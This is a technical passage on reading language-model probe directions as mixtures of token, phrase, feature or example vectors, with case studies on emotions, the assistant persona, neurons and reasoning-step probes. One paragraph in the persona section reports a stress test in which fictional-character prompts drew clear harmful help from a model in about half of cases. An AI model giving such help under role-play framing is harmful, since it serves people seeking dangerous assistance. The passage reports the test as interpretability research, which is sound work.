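Anthropic, whose researchers wrote the J-lens paper, invited outside experts to comment on it. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a review by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda accepts that the paper found a space in which the model stores intermediate results, and his team reproduced the core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

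Nanda takes seriously an alternative explanation of the question-answering swaps, in which the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general direction for capital cities. Swapping "France" for another country would then change the answer directly, without any intermediate step in the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues addressed this by also swapping the answers themselves and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier, as expected if the model works out the country first. Nanda finds this persuasive, although the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts in his own replication.

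His other reservations apply to any token mixture. He doubts that concepts correspond one-to-one with tokens, and regards J-lens vectors as noisy approximations to the directions the model uses. Interventions may magnify that noise, because removing a J-lens vector takes away only part of the concept, and pushing harder to remove the rest also amplifies the vector's error. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. He expects many false positives and would use the lens mainly to suggest hypotheses. It seems right to treat an untested token list the same way.

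The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache questioned whether 25 active tokens meant 25 separate ideas, since several tokens may describe one object or scene. Analyses that the researchers added after seeing a first draft of the neuroscientists' commentary suggest that active tokens often overlap in this way. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-lens at once across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words shared a category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. If probe directions behave similarly, "whale" in a probe's token list may mean only that the probe responds to animals, which is another reason to group related tokens.

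### Removing one part of a neuron

Neurons offer a more direct test than trained probes, because the model certainly uses them. In the models that Avrahamy and colleagues studied, a neuron takes the dot product of its gate weights with the hidden state to determine how strongly it fires. The gate weights are, in effect, a probe that the model built for itself. To test a channel $v$, scaled to length one, they removed it from the weight vector:

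$$w_{\text{ablated}} = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

One test collected the 1,000 inputs that activated each neuron most, from 2 million tokens of text, and assigned each input to the channel with which it had the largest dot product. Removing that channel reduced the neuron's activation on the input towards zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because removing $v$ lowers the neuron's dot product with an input $h$ by $(w \cdot v)(v \cdot h)$, and the researchers chose the channel for which $v \cdot h$ was largest. But the arithmetic doesn't require the neuron to lose nearly all its activation, or the other channels to have so little effect. Removing a random direction with the same cosine to $w$ would be a useful control, since it would show how much activation disappears when the direction has no meaning.

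Avrahamy and colleagues used a different method to test the output weights, which determine what a neuron adds to the hidden state. They inserted the weight vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever it is given, and counted how often the generated words were among the channel's top 50 tokens. Removing the channel cut that frequency by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised it by 14% to 24% on average, but this effect varied widely between cases, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 points.

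The same procedure would work on a probe, with each token or group of related tokens in the mixture taking the place of a channel. The researcher removes one group at a time from the original $w$, not from the mixture, and records which texts' scores fall the most. If removing the "red" group lowers the scores of texts about red things but not those of texts about triangles, the "red" and "triangle" groups describe separable parts of the probe. If removing any group lowers every score about equally, a single concept is spread across the tokens, and their individual weights mean little.

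## Which directions have been read in tokens, and which have not

Researchers have published token readings for several kinds of direction, but few of those directions come from trained probes. Most are differences between average hidden states or the output weights of single neurons. The clearest readings are of properties that have their own words, such as anger. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, but it covers only part of what a probe can detect.

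### Why some classes should be readable

A language model is trained to predict tokens, so its final hidden state has to hold information that helps predict the next one. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, treats that state as a set of coordinates for the distribution over next tokens. A linear probe can then recognise a class if the evidence for it is reflected in the next-token probabilities. Wang splits the probe's excess error (how much worse it does than the best possible classifier) into two parts. Estimation error comes from having few labelled texts and shrinks as more are added. Representation error comes from pretraining, and adding labels does not remove it. It is small when a linear score can approximate the evidence for the class.

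For a class with characteristic tokens, the softmax supplies the token mixture directly. Let $A$ be the tokens that favour the class and $B$ the tokens that count against it. The log-odds that the next token comes from $A$ rather than $B$ are

$$L(h) = \log \sum_{t \in A} e^{u_t \cdot h} - \log \sum_{t \in B} e^{u_t \cdot h}$$

and the direction in which they rise fastest is

$$\nabla L(h) = \sum_{t \in A} p(t \mid A)\, u_t - \sum_{t \in B} p(t \mid B)\, u_t$$

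where $p(t \mid A)$ is the token's share of the total probability of $A$. This is the two-list form from the section on non-negative weights, with the weights in each list summing to one.

Suppose a model gives 6% to "great", 2% to "lovely", 3% to "awful" and 1% to "dull" after "The film was". The positive mixture is then 0.75 "great" plus 0.25 "lovely", and the negative mixture is 0.75 "awful" plus 0.25 "dull". In a review of a holiday cottage, "lovely" might be more likely than "great", which would change the weights. A probe uses the same direction for every text, so it can match the log-odds between the two lists well only if the shares within each list stay fairly stable, or if the tokens in a list have similar vectors.

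Wang also proves that tokens used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Let $D$ be the squared distance between two token vectors, and $H$ the Hellinger distance between the contexts in which the two tokens occur, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Then

$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-cD}} - \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}} \;\le\; H \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - e^{-CD}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}}$$

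where $\varepsilon$ is the model's average prediction error, $p_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarer token, and $c$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the model. This explains why words on one topic tend to lie close together. It also implies that "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" lie close together, so a probe that tells those two apart must rely on the small difference between their vectors.

The guarantee is weak for most of a real vocabulary. $H$ can't exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out when $\varepsilon$ is larger than $p_{\min}$. The average token in a vocabulary of 256,000 has a frequency of about four in a million, and no real model predicts text to within four millionths of a nat (the unit of $\varepsilon$). The pattern can still hold where the proof doesn't guarantee it. In Wang's simulation of 16 groups of related tokens, the distances between groups had a rank correlation of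 0.79 with the differences between their contexts.

Wang analyses an idealised model with unlimited training text, and the argument applies to the state that the softmax receives. It therefore doesn't cover a probe at a middle layer, or a property that has little effect on the next token, such as whether the text so far has an even number of words. It also doesn't limit how many tokens the description needs. A class may depend on a thousand tokens that each favour it slightly. A linear probe could detect that class well, even though any list of ten tokens would leave most of it out.

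### Word categories in the unembedding matrix

If related words have similar vectors, a linear classifier should be able to pick out a category from the unembedding matrix alone. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Read Out*, using 35 broad categories from WordNet, such as nouns for animals. For each category, they trained a logistic probe on two-thirds of the token vectors to separate those in the category from all the others, then tested it on the remaining third. In Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints, the categories became decodable between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining.

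The study measures balanced accuracy, which averages the share of members and the share of non-members that the probe gets right. If 20 tokens out of 10,000 name animals, a probe that always answers "no" is right 99.8% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. Three controls test whether a category differs from other words only in superficial ways, such as frequency or vector length. One trains a probe on these features alone, another replaces each category with a matched random set of tokens, and the third shuffles labels among similar tokens. A random split can put "dog" among the training words and "dogs" among the test words, so keeping all forms that share a lemma on the same side of the split gives a stricter test.

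These probes are token mixtures by construction. With the usual penalty on squared weights, of strength $\lambda$, logistic regression always finds a direction of the form

$$w = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_t (y_t - p_t)\, u_t$$

where $u_t$ is a centred token vector from the training set, $y_t$ is 1 for members and 0 for the rest, and $p_t$ is the probability that the probe assigns. Members have positive weights and all other tokens have negative ones. But the sum runs over every training token, so an exact mixture exists without any guarantee of a short one.

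A more important limit is that these probes classify token vectors, whereas the probes in the rest of this reference classify hidden states. The direction $w$ takes the place of the hidden state $h$ in the dot product $u_t \cdot h$. Adding $w$ to a final hidden state (after normalisation) would raise the scores of animal words, including those not used to find $w$, relative to other words. So $w$ is closer to a steering vector than to a detector of texts about animals, whose direction might be quite different.

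In the same study, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 ranked "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". When He and colleagues scored that hidden state with the finished model's token vectors, "are" ranked higher. In the 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models, linear probes could detect whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's own token vectors expressed it. Token vectors from any intermediate checkpoint also failed to express it in those early states. A probe on an early checkpoint may therefore read poorly in tokens because the token vectors are not fully trained, and it is worth repeating the fit with the final ones.

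### Emotions in Gemma-2

Emotions are a good test for token readings because they have familiar names. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* repeats an earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time using the base Gemma-2 27B model, which has no training as an assistant. It uses 205,200 short stories written by Claude, covering 171 emotions and 100 topics. For each emotion, the study averages the hidden states from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracts the average over all emotions. It then removes the top directions of variation in neutral dialogues that together account for half of the variance.

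Claude wrote each story under instructions not to name its emotion. In a hand-checked sample of 300 stories, none broke this rule and 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. So if a vector's top token is "anger", that can't simply be because the word appeared often in the stories.

The study reads the vectors at layer 31 of 46 by ranking raw token vectors, with no fitted mixture. These are some of the results:

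| Emotion | Top five tokens |
|---|---|
| Angry | "anger", "Anger" (twice, as separate tokens), "rage", "angrily" |
| Proud | "proud", "proudly", "prou", "proudest", "beaming" |
| Desperate | "desperate", "desesper", "desperation", a Japanese word for "kind", "afford" |
| Loving | "goofy", "tenderness", a rare Chinese character, the Portuguese for "hearts", "licate" |
| Guilty | "guilt", "carteles", "irée", a rare Korean syllable, "etl" |

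The readings for anger, fear and anxiety are easy to recognise, while those for love and inspiration are less consistent. The token lists for Gemma were noisier than those for Claude. For guilt, Claude's top tokens were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed".

The lists leave out the gains of the final normalisation. The section on choosing token vectors recommends including them in a dictionary, but here they made the lists worse. With the gains, "guilt" fell out of the top five for guilt, and fragments filled the list for sadness. The replication's explanation is that a difference between averages lacks the large baseline of a real hidden state, so the gains magnify dimensions unrelated to the emotion. This may be right, but a more readable list isn't necessarily more accurate. The gains would help determine how an emotion vector added to the final hidden state affects the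 logits. But at layer 31, more than a dozen layers transform the vector before the gains apply, so neither list describes its effect on the output. The natural next test would be to use J-lens vectors with the gains folded in.

With the gains included, the study also tracked the rank of each vector's own emotion word among the 256,000 tokens. The median rank was about 23,700 at layer 22, 5,400 at layer 23 and 3,900 at layer 24. A random direction would have a median rank of about 128,000, so the vectors at layer 22 already had some connection with their words, though a top-ten list would not have shown it. The ranks improved at nearly the same depth as the angles between the emotion vectors changed, which the study measured without using token vectors. Word frequency explained at most about 7% of the variation in when each emotion became readable.

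An emotion's name is an incomplete guide to what its vector responds to. On 47,274 documents from outside the stories, at least 52% of the vectors had their highest scores on tokens that the study classified as expressing no concept. When a document contained the emotion's own word, that word got the highest score only 6.1% of the time. These results don't contradict the token lists, because a hidden state at any position can reflect the emotion of the whole passage.

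Some of the emotional structure also comes from the stories' vocabulary. When the study averaged the input vectors of the stories' tokens, without running the model, the main axis of the emotion vectors had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. The second axis's correlation with ratings of arousal (how intense or activated an emotion is) rose from 0.18 for the averaged input vectors to 0.67 at layer 31. Evidently, pleasantness depends more on word choice than arousal does, and the model has to compute arousal from the context. The study didn't read either axis in tokens, so whether arousal is harder to describe in words remains untested.

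### The assistant persona in 31 languages

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* compares several ways of reading the same directions. The section on computing mixtures used this study to show that the first token of a mixture can be much more stable than the later ones.

The directions come from layer 32 of Qwen3-32B. In each language, the model answered 50 questions as itself and while playing 30 roles, such as an alien, a shaman and a journalist. Each language's direction is the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of answer, counting only role-playing answers that another model judged to be fully in character. Two independent English runs gave directions with a cosine of 0.969, so sampling noise has little effect on the English direction. The Swahili direction varied more, with a cosine of 0.886 between runs.

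The raw logit lens gave nothing interpretable in any of the 31 languages. Its top tokens for English included the fragments "-pill" and "kari", the Italian for "down" and the Chinese for "comprehensively advance". J-lens vectors gave "recommendations", "policies" or a similar plural noun as the first token in 30 languages. Both readings used the same directions, so the difference must come from the lens. This is probably the best published evidence that failing to read a middle-layer direction with raw token vectors does little to show that words can't describe it.

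The fitting method mattered too. The mixture from pursuit and the plain ranking had the same first token in only 4 of 31 languages, although the two methods should agree on that token when they use the same vectors. In Javanese, the ranking started with a comma and the mixture with "activities". In Burmese, the ranking started with an invisible hyphen and the mixture with "actions". The most likely explanation is that the fit scaled the J-lens vectors to a common length and the ranking didn't.

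The opposite end of the ranking contained words for "eternal" in 27 languages and "forever" in 14, many of them Chinese literary terms. It also contained the German adult term "Erotische" in 28. But a similar word, "erotik", ranked first at the assistant end for the Chinese direction. A word that appears at both ends may reflect its J-lens vector more than the persona. Reading a few unrelated directions with the same dictionary would show whether the word appears there too.

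None of the lists contains the word "assistant". The study concludes that most of the directions still encode the assistant, but the contrast between "recommendations" and "eternal" could equally reflect the difference between practical and literary prose. Both averages cover answers to the same questions, so the subject matter should largely cancel, but an alien or a shaman writes in a different style from the assistant. A sparse autoencoder gave similar results. Its features at the assistant end included explanatory writing and legal or policy text, and those at the other end included poetic language.

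The study didn't report how closely its mixtures match the directions, so the fit can't be compared with the chance baselines from the previous section. It tested whether the model uses the directions, with prompts that ask for harmful help from a fictional character. On average across nine languages, the model gave clear harmful help in 51.1% of cases. Adding a direction reduced this to 22.9%, and subtracting one raised it to 57.7%. Those interventions used the whole direction, so they don't show that the part described by "recommendations" was responsible.

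### What individual neurons add

When a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector, its output weights, to the hidden state. Shone and Dunlap (2026) read these vectors with the J-lens in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron at layer 28 promotes "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name, and the neuron looks puzzling to a researcher who examines only those texts.

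This is good evidence that output vectors can have simple token readings, but it also shows why the result doesn't transfer to probes, which detect things in the text. The token "John" describes what the neuron contributes, not the passwords or Gospels that a probe for the same texts would have to recognise. The input weights that Avrahamy and colleagues split into channels are a closer match to a probe, since they determine when a neuron fires.

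The "John" neuron also shows why signs matter. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, but this one's activation is always negative when its gate is open, so it adds the negative of its output vector $w$. A non-negative mixture fitted to $w$ would describe a direction the neuron never adds, so the researcher has to fit $-w$ instead.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If the same is true of trained probes, probes for one property at neighbouring layers should have similar token lists, which is easy to check. Facts were more spread out across neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, although those neurons generally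 represented related concepts.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose each neuron using its J-lens tokens, the passages that activated it most, and automated descriptions. These neurons generally did better than searches by keyword or similarity, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Token readings can evidently help to find a useful detector, but how much they helped here is unclear because the selection also used the passages and descriptions.

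### The importance probes

The clearest published failure to read probes in tokens is in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, which trains probes to predict which steps in a model's reasoning are important. The tokens that ranked highest against these probes made no sense at any layer tested.

The test was a raw logit-lens ranking, the same kind of reading that found nothing in the persona directions, so it doesn't show that a fitted mixture would fail. But fitting a mixture to the same raw vectors might not help much, because pursuit would start from the same meaningless top token if the vectors have equal lengths. The changes most likely to matter are:

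- using J-lens vectors in the middle layers;
- scaling all the vectors to the same length;
- matching the probe's scores instead of its numbers, as in the covariance-weighted fit.

The covariance-weighted fit is especially relevant to these probes because they are trained, so they may contain noise-cancelling weights that the persona and emotion directions lack. If the weighted fit also returned nonsense, the case against describing the probes with tokens would be much stronger.

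The importance of a step may have no good token description. A step can matter because it corrects an earlier error, introduces a useful variable or rules out a possibility, and these have no vocabulary in common. Words such as "therefore" or "wait" might accompany some important steps without making them important. This is only a guess about why the ranking failed, and nobody appears to have published a test that fits the importance direction as a non-negative mixture of token vectors.

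### Topics, abstract properties and relations

| Direction | Where it comes from | Reading method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, Gemma-2 27B | Difference between averages | Ranking of raw token vectors | Clear for anger and pride, mixed for love and guilt |
| Assistant persona, Qwen3-32B | Difference between averages | Ranking of raw token vectors | Nothing interpretable |
| Assistant persona, Qwen3-32B | Difference between averages | Mixture of J-lens vectors | Related first token, disorderly later ones |
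| Neuron outputs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The model's own weights | J-lens | A clear token in the published example |
| Importance of reasoning steps | Trained probe | Ranking of raw token vectors | Nothing interpretable |

The cases support a modest pattern in which directions for things people name directly, such as an emotion or a person, can have recognisable token lists. The WordNet probes fit this pattern, since the unembedding matrix groups words by category. The persona is more abstract, and its lists contain words that tend to accompany it, but not its name. There is no published reading of a probe direction for a relation. The result on who did what to whom comes from decomposing hidden states, which, as explained earlier, doesn't show what a token mixture could do as a probe.

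The apparent difference between emotions and importance may instead come from how the directions were obtained or which lens was used to read them. The successful readings in the table are of directions that came from averages or the model's own weights. The importance probes, whose readings failed, were the only ones trained on hidden states, and they were also read with the weakest method.

Shin and colleagues' label words, from the first section, avoid part of this problem because a single trained classifier produced all of them. The words for contradiction were sensible, but those for the neutral relation were fragments, which suggests that readability depends partly on the property. Contradiction is a relation between two sentences, so relations may be readable, although a probe may respond more to words typical of contradictions, such as "nobody", than to the relation. The evidence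 also comes from much older models.

A small experiment could distinguish these explanations. At one layer of one model, a researcher would train a probe for anger and another for importance, and compute the difference between class averages for each property. The researcher would then fit all four directions with raw token vectors and with J-lens vectors. If, with both dictionaries, the anger directions gave "anger" and the importance directions gave nonsense, the likely obstacle would be the property itself. If only the trained probes gave nonsense, the noise correction in their weights would be a better explanation, and the next step would be to try the covariance-weighted fit.

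## What to use when tokens cannot name the direction

Some probes will still have a large residual, or a word list with no common theme, after the researcher has tried J-lens vectors and the covariance-weighted fit. The researcher can then change the dictionary, because the vectors in a mixture don't have to come from single tokens. With any other set of vectors, the probe's score still splits into a weighted sum and a residual term, and the fitting procedures, chance baselines and residual tests work as before. But the terms measure different things, so the reader interprets phrases, groups of related tokens or example texts, depending on the dictionary.

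If the residual is large, the mixture needs vectors that point in other directions. If the residual is small but the list of tokens makes no sense, the mixture already matches the probe and only needs regrouping into units a person can read.

### Concepts longer than one token

No token stands for "black hole". A mixture can contain "black" and "hole", but the sum of their scores might also be high for a text about black socks with holes in them. *Concept Lens*, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, builds one vector for the whole phrase:

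1. Take the high-ranking J-lens tokens for a hidden state, such as "black", as possible first tokens. Give the model the original text and have it complete each one into a phrase.
2. Put each phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and then continues with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris."
3. Average the hidden states over that sentence, after subtracting the usual state at each position.
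4. Rank the phrases, together with all single tokens, by how well they match the original hidden state.

Only the phrase varies in the second step, so whatever remains after the subtraction should reflect it. In symbols, the phrase $C$ gets the vector

$$v_C = \sum_p \alpha_p\,(h_p - \mu_p), \qquad \alpha_p \ge 0, \quad \sum_p \alpha_p = 1$$

where $\mu_p$ is the usual state at position $p$. The method sets the weights $\alpha_p$ using single-token words, for which J-lens vectors already exist.

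The vector $v_C$ is a displacement of the hidden state, so it should not go into a probe's dictionary as it stands. The method's scoring rule implies a suitable conversion. With $g$ for the gains and $J_\ell$ for the average Jacobian, the phrase's score is proportional to $e_C \cdot h$, where

$$e_C = J_\ell^\top (g \odot \hat u_C), \qquad \hat u_C = \frac{g \odot J_\ell v_C}{\lVert g \odot J_\ell v_C \rVert}$$

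This is the formula for a J-lens vector with $\hat u_C$ in place of the token's row, so a researcher can add $e_C$ to the dictionary beside the J-lens vectors and refit. The coefficient on $e_C$ means the same as a token's coefficient, apart from scale.

To check the vectors, the paper split each of 500 single-token words into two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and built a vector from the pieces. The closest of the 500 original J-lens vectors belonged to the correct word 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. Averaging the vectors of the two pieces, or using only the first, got at most 66.8% right.

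The harder test used 2,400 prompts that hinted at a phrase without stating it, on five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Concept Lens put the phrase among its top ten entries at some middle layer for 36.6% of prompts on average. This rose to 54.5% when Concept Lens used the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens designed to work better at early layers. The figure for Template Lens, which scores a fixed list of 38,400 concepts, was 21.7%.

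Concept Lens failed mostly because it never proposed the right phrase. When the researchers added that phrase to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts. This is encouraging for probes, because someone studying a probe usually has some idea of what it detects and can write candidate phrases by hand. They could get more candidates by running the first step on the texts that the probe scores highest. The chance baseline should then be a fit with the same number of unrelated phrases.

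The phrase vectors also affect the model's answers. Adding the vector for a different concept brought the answer matching that concept into the model's top ten in 20% to 58% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions of the same size. All these tests were on hidden states, and no one has published results for the method on probe directions.

Concept Lens takes little preparation if a lens already exists. Calibrating all 52 layers used in the paper for Qwen3.6-27B took 0.1 hours on an A100 GPU, while building Template Lens's list took 20 to 30 hours plus $1,500 to $2,000 in fees for another model. Phrase vectors are worth trying when a list contains fragments or half of a familiar expression. They are unlikely to help with a property that no word or phrase names.

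### Regrouping tokens into shared features

A list can also be hard to read because tokens are the wrong size of unit. The word "bug" has one token vector for insects and software faults alike, while "defect" and its Chinese translation have two vectors for one idea. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix rather than on hidden states. It rewrites each token vector as

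$$u_t = \mu + \sum_i z_{t,i}\, d_i + r_t$$

where $\mu$ is an offset common to all tokens, the $d_i$ are feature directions that many tokens share, and $r_t$ is what the features miss. In the main version, at most 256 of the coefficients $z_{t,i}$ are nonzero for any token.

The method can decompose any weighted sum of token scores, and a token mixture is one. Substituting the formula into the mixture gives

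$$\sum_t a_t u_t = \Big(\sum_t a_t\Big)\mu + \sum_i \beta_i\, d_i + \sum_t a_t r_t, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_t a_t\, z_{t,i}$$

Suppose a mixture has weights of 0.5 on "bug", 0.3 on "flaw" and 0.2 on "crash". Suppose also that these tokens have coefficients of 1, 3 and 2 on a "defect" feature, and 2, 0 and 0 on an "insect" feature. The mixture then has a coefficient of $0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.8$ on "defect" and 1.0 on "insect". Its "defect" coefficient is larger even though "bug" alone has a larger coefficient on "insect".

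Each feature contributes $\beta_i\,(d_i \cdot h)$ to a text's score. This contribution is in logits at the last layer and can be negative. For a probe at an earlier layer, the researcher carries $\mu$, the features and the remainders back through the Jacobian, just as with the token vectors.

Regrouping only rewrites the mixture, so it cannot shrink the gap between the mixture and the probe. It also adds a second residual, $\sum_t a_t r_t$, which the researcher should report separately. Fitting $w$ directly to the feature directions might reduce that gap, but He and colleagues did not try this.

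In tests on six models, the features reproduced the difference between two logits with the right sign and an error below half its size in 71.6% to 81.2% of about 1,350 cases per model. This was 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points better than the strongest of six simpler methods. The smallest differences were the hardest to reproduce, and only 23% of them met the same standard.

The model card for the released *Sparse Readout Prism* dictionaries describes a gate that checks each score separately and withholds the explanation if the features fail to preserve that score. The gate is needed because features can fit the token vectors well overall and still get individual scores wrong. On Gemma-4-E2B, the features explained 83% of the variance of the token vectors, but replacing the vectors with their reconstructions left the model's top prediction unchanged only 33% of the time. Probe readings could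 follow the same rule by omitting the feature list for any text on which the second residual is large.

The feature list may be no shorter than the token list. Across the six models, it typically took 65 to 107 features to account for 80% of the total size of the contributions to a score. The displays in He et al. merge features with overlapping tokens, and a probe reading would need the same merging. The features also vary with the random seed. A newly trained dictionary recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens that two earlier ones agreed on for the same comparison, so publishing the tokens in each group is safer than publishing feature numbers.

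Training a dictionary took roughly 6 to 12 hours on one A40 GPU, and released dictionaries cover eight models. The method is useful when a mixture fits well but its token list is full of spellings, translations or ambiguous words.

### When the lens changes the language

He and colleagues built the features partly to study a problem with any J-lens dictionary: the average Jacobian depends on the texts used to compute it. They fitted one lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 English texts and another on 100 Chinese texts, then read the same hidden states with both. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. Using 300 texts per lens instead of 100 hardly changed how often the two disagreed.

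On Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on separate samples of the same language differed on only 1% to 10%, so chance differences between samples of text do not explain the difference between languages.

The underlying features were often more stable than the words. In a comment posted with *Sparse Readout Prism* on Hugging Face, the researchers write that the same feature dominated under both Qwen lenses on 77 of 80 prompts. The comment doesn't give a layer or a counting rule, and the paper's own figures for the 80 prompts are lower at every layer tested:

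| Layer of Qwen3.5-9B | Different top tokens | Same dominant feature |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 80% | 26% |
| 24 | 66% | 70% |
| 26 | 51% | 75% |
| 29 | 62% | 70% |

The last column includes prompts on which the lenses agreed about the token. Where they disagreed, they shared a dominant feature in 44% of cases. That overlap is still large, but too small to support treating the features as fully independent of the lens.

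The words in a probe's J-lens mixture could change in the same way, so an English list is weak evidence that the probe or the model works in English. A researcher can fit a second lens on text in another language, decompose the probe again and compare the two mixtures by their feature weights $\beta_i$. If the words are translations of each other and the features match, the second mixture supports the original reading. If the features differ too, as they usually did at layer 21, the list depends on the lens as well as the probe. Fitting a lens on 100 texts took about 11 A40 GPU-hours.

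### Probes on sparse-autoencoder features

A probe for ungrammatical sentences is a poor candidate for a word list, since almost any word can appear in one. A sparse autoencoder trained on hidden states may nevertheless have a feature for them, which a person can identify by reading the texts that activate it. The researcher passes each hidden state through the autoencoder and trains a classifier on a few of the resulting activations:

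$$\text{score}(h) = b + \sum_{i \in S} c_i\, f_i(h), \qquad f_i(h) \ge 0$$

Each activation $f_i(h)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present, in the autoencoder's units, and $c_i can be positive or negative. The activation stays at zero until the hidden state passes a threshold, so the score is not linear in $h$, and in general no direction $w$ reproduces it. The new classifier therefore replaces the original probe rather than explaining it.

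*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared such classifiers with ordinary probes on 113 datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The feature probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the classes. At the last token, they beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. They also had no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

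A readable feature can mislead. A feature labelled as mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English text, but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was inactive on the French phrase. Some labels were also wrong. For example, the best feature for Italian places, with an AUC of 0.989, was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The features did reveal useful things about the data. One was active on ungrammatical sentences and exposed many wrong labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset. On sentences where three language models outvoted the original label, that feature alone was more accurate than a probe on 128 features, and the probe was considerably more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. Another feature, active on full stops, separated human text from ChatGPT's because the ChatGPT samples ended in a full stop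 more often.

Kantamneni and colleagues later found both problems without an autoencoder. They found the second by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it scored highest, which was mostly on punctuation. Anyone with a probe can do this, and it explains the original direction rather than a substitute. But it tends to reveal only the probe's most prominent component, whereas a feature probe can list several.

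*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes two controls worth copying. One is a probe on 20 randomly chosen active features, and the other uses only the direction in which hidden states vary most. If either does as well as the selected features, those features' labels explain little. Texts are also a better guide to the features than token rankings, since *Query Lens* (2026) notes that many features, especially in early layers, have diffuse or uninterpretable token lists.

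For a model with published autoencoders, such as Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-8B, using them takes little extra work. For other models, the researcher has to train one for the probe's layer.

### Describing a probe by example texts

The last alternative uses hidden states as the dictionary. Leask and Al Moubayed decompose probe directions into weighted sums of as few as ten hidden states while maintaining task performance. The small number is the notable part, because a sum over all the training texts always exists. Penalised logistic regression builds its direction from their hidden states, just as it built the WordNet probes from token vectors.

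A plain sum of hidden states does not keep its weights when the coordinates change, for the same reason that steering vectors do not. Leask and Al Moubayed's probes are invariant to such changes. One construction with this property uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and the average state $\bar h$:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\sum_i a_i\,(h_i - \bar h)$$

Each term in the score then measures how similar a new text is to example $i$, with less weight on dimensions that vary widely. The invariance also helps when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Leask and Al Moubayed found that a simple transformation of the hidden states is sometimes part of the reason a probe transfers badly between the two. A researcher could run the same ten texts through the fine-tuned model, recompute $w$ with the old weights, and check whether the accuracy recovers.

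This dictionary of hidden states can reduce a large residual because the probe's direction also came from hidden states. It can also represent the absence of a feature. A probe for "any language except French" could have positive weights on texts in several languages and negative weights on French ones, where a negative weight means "unlike this text". The dictionary takes little work to prepare, since the researcher already has the hidden states and needs neither a lens nor an autoencoder.

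The drawback is that a text has many properties. If the examples with positive weights are all polite, long and about travel, a reader can't tell which of these matters. The blind prediction test described earlier would show whether readers guess correctly. Editing one property of an example and recomputing its similarity to $w$ can also help identify which property matters.

### Matching the method to the symptom

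No published study appears to have run all these methods on the same probe, so the rows below are not ranked.

| Symptom | Method to try | What each term measures | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list contains fragments or half of an expression | Phrase vectors from Concept Lens | Match with a phrase | A lens and a brief calibration |
| The fit is good, but spellings, translations or ambiguous words fill the list | Features from Sparse Readout Prism | Contribution of a group of related tokens, in logits at the last layer | A released dictionary, or 6 to 12 GPU hours |
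| The words may depend on the lens | A second lens fitted on other text, compared by features | Same as above | About 11 GPU hours for a 9-billion-parameter model |
| The class has no characteristic words, and a replacement classifier is acceptable | Probe on sparse-autoencoder features | Activation of a feature, described by texts | A published autoencoder, or training one |
| The class has no characteristic words, and the original probe needs explaining | The probe's highest-scoring passages in a large text collection | The probe's own score | One pass over the collection |
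| The residual stays large with every token dictionary | Weighted sum of about ten hidden states | Similarity to an example text | The training texts' hidden states |
| The probe responds to an absence | The same weighted sum, with negative weights | Similarity to an example, counted against the class | The same hidden states |
| The features fail to preserve a text's score | No feature explanation for that text | The unexplained part of the score | None |
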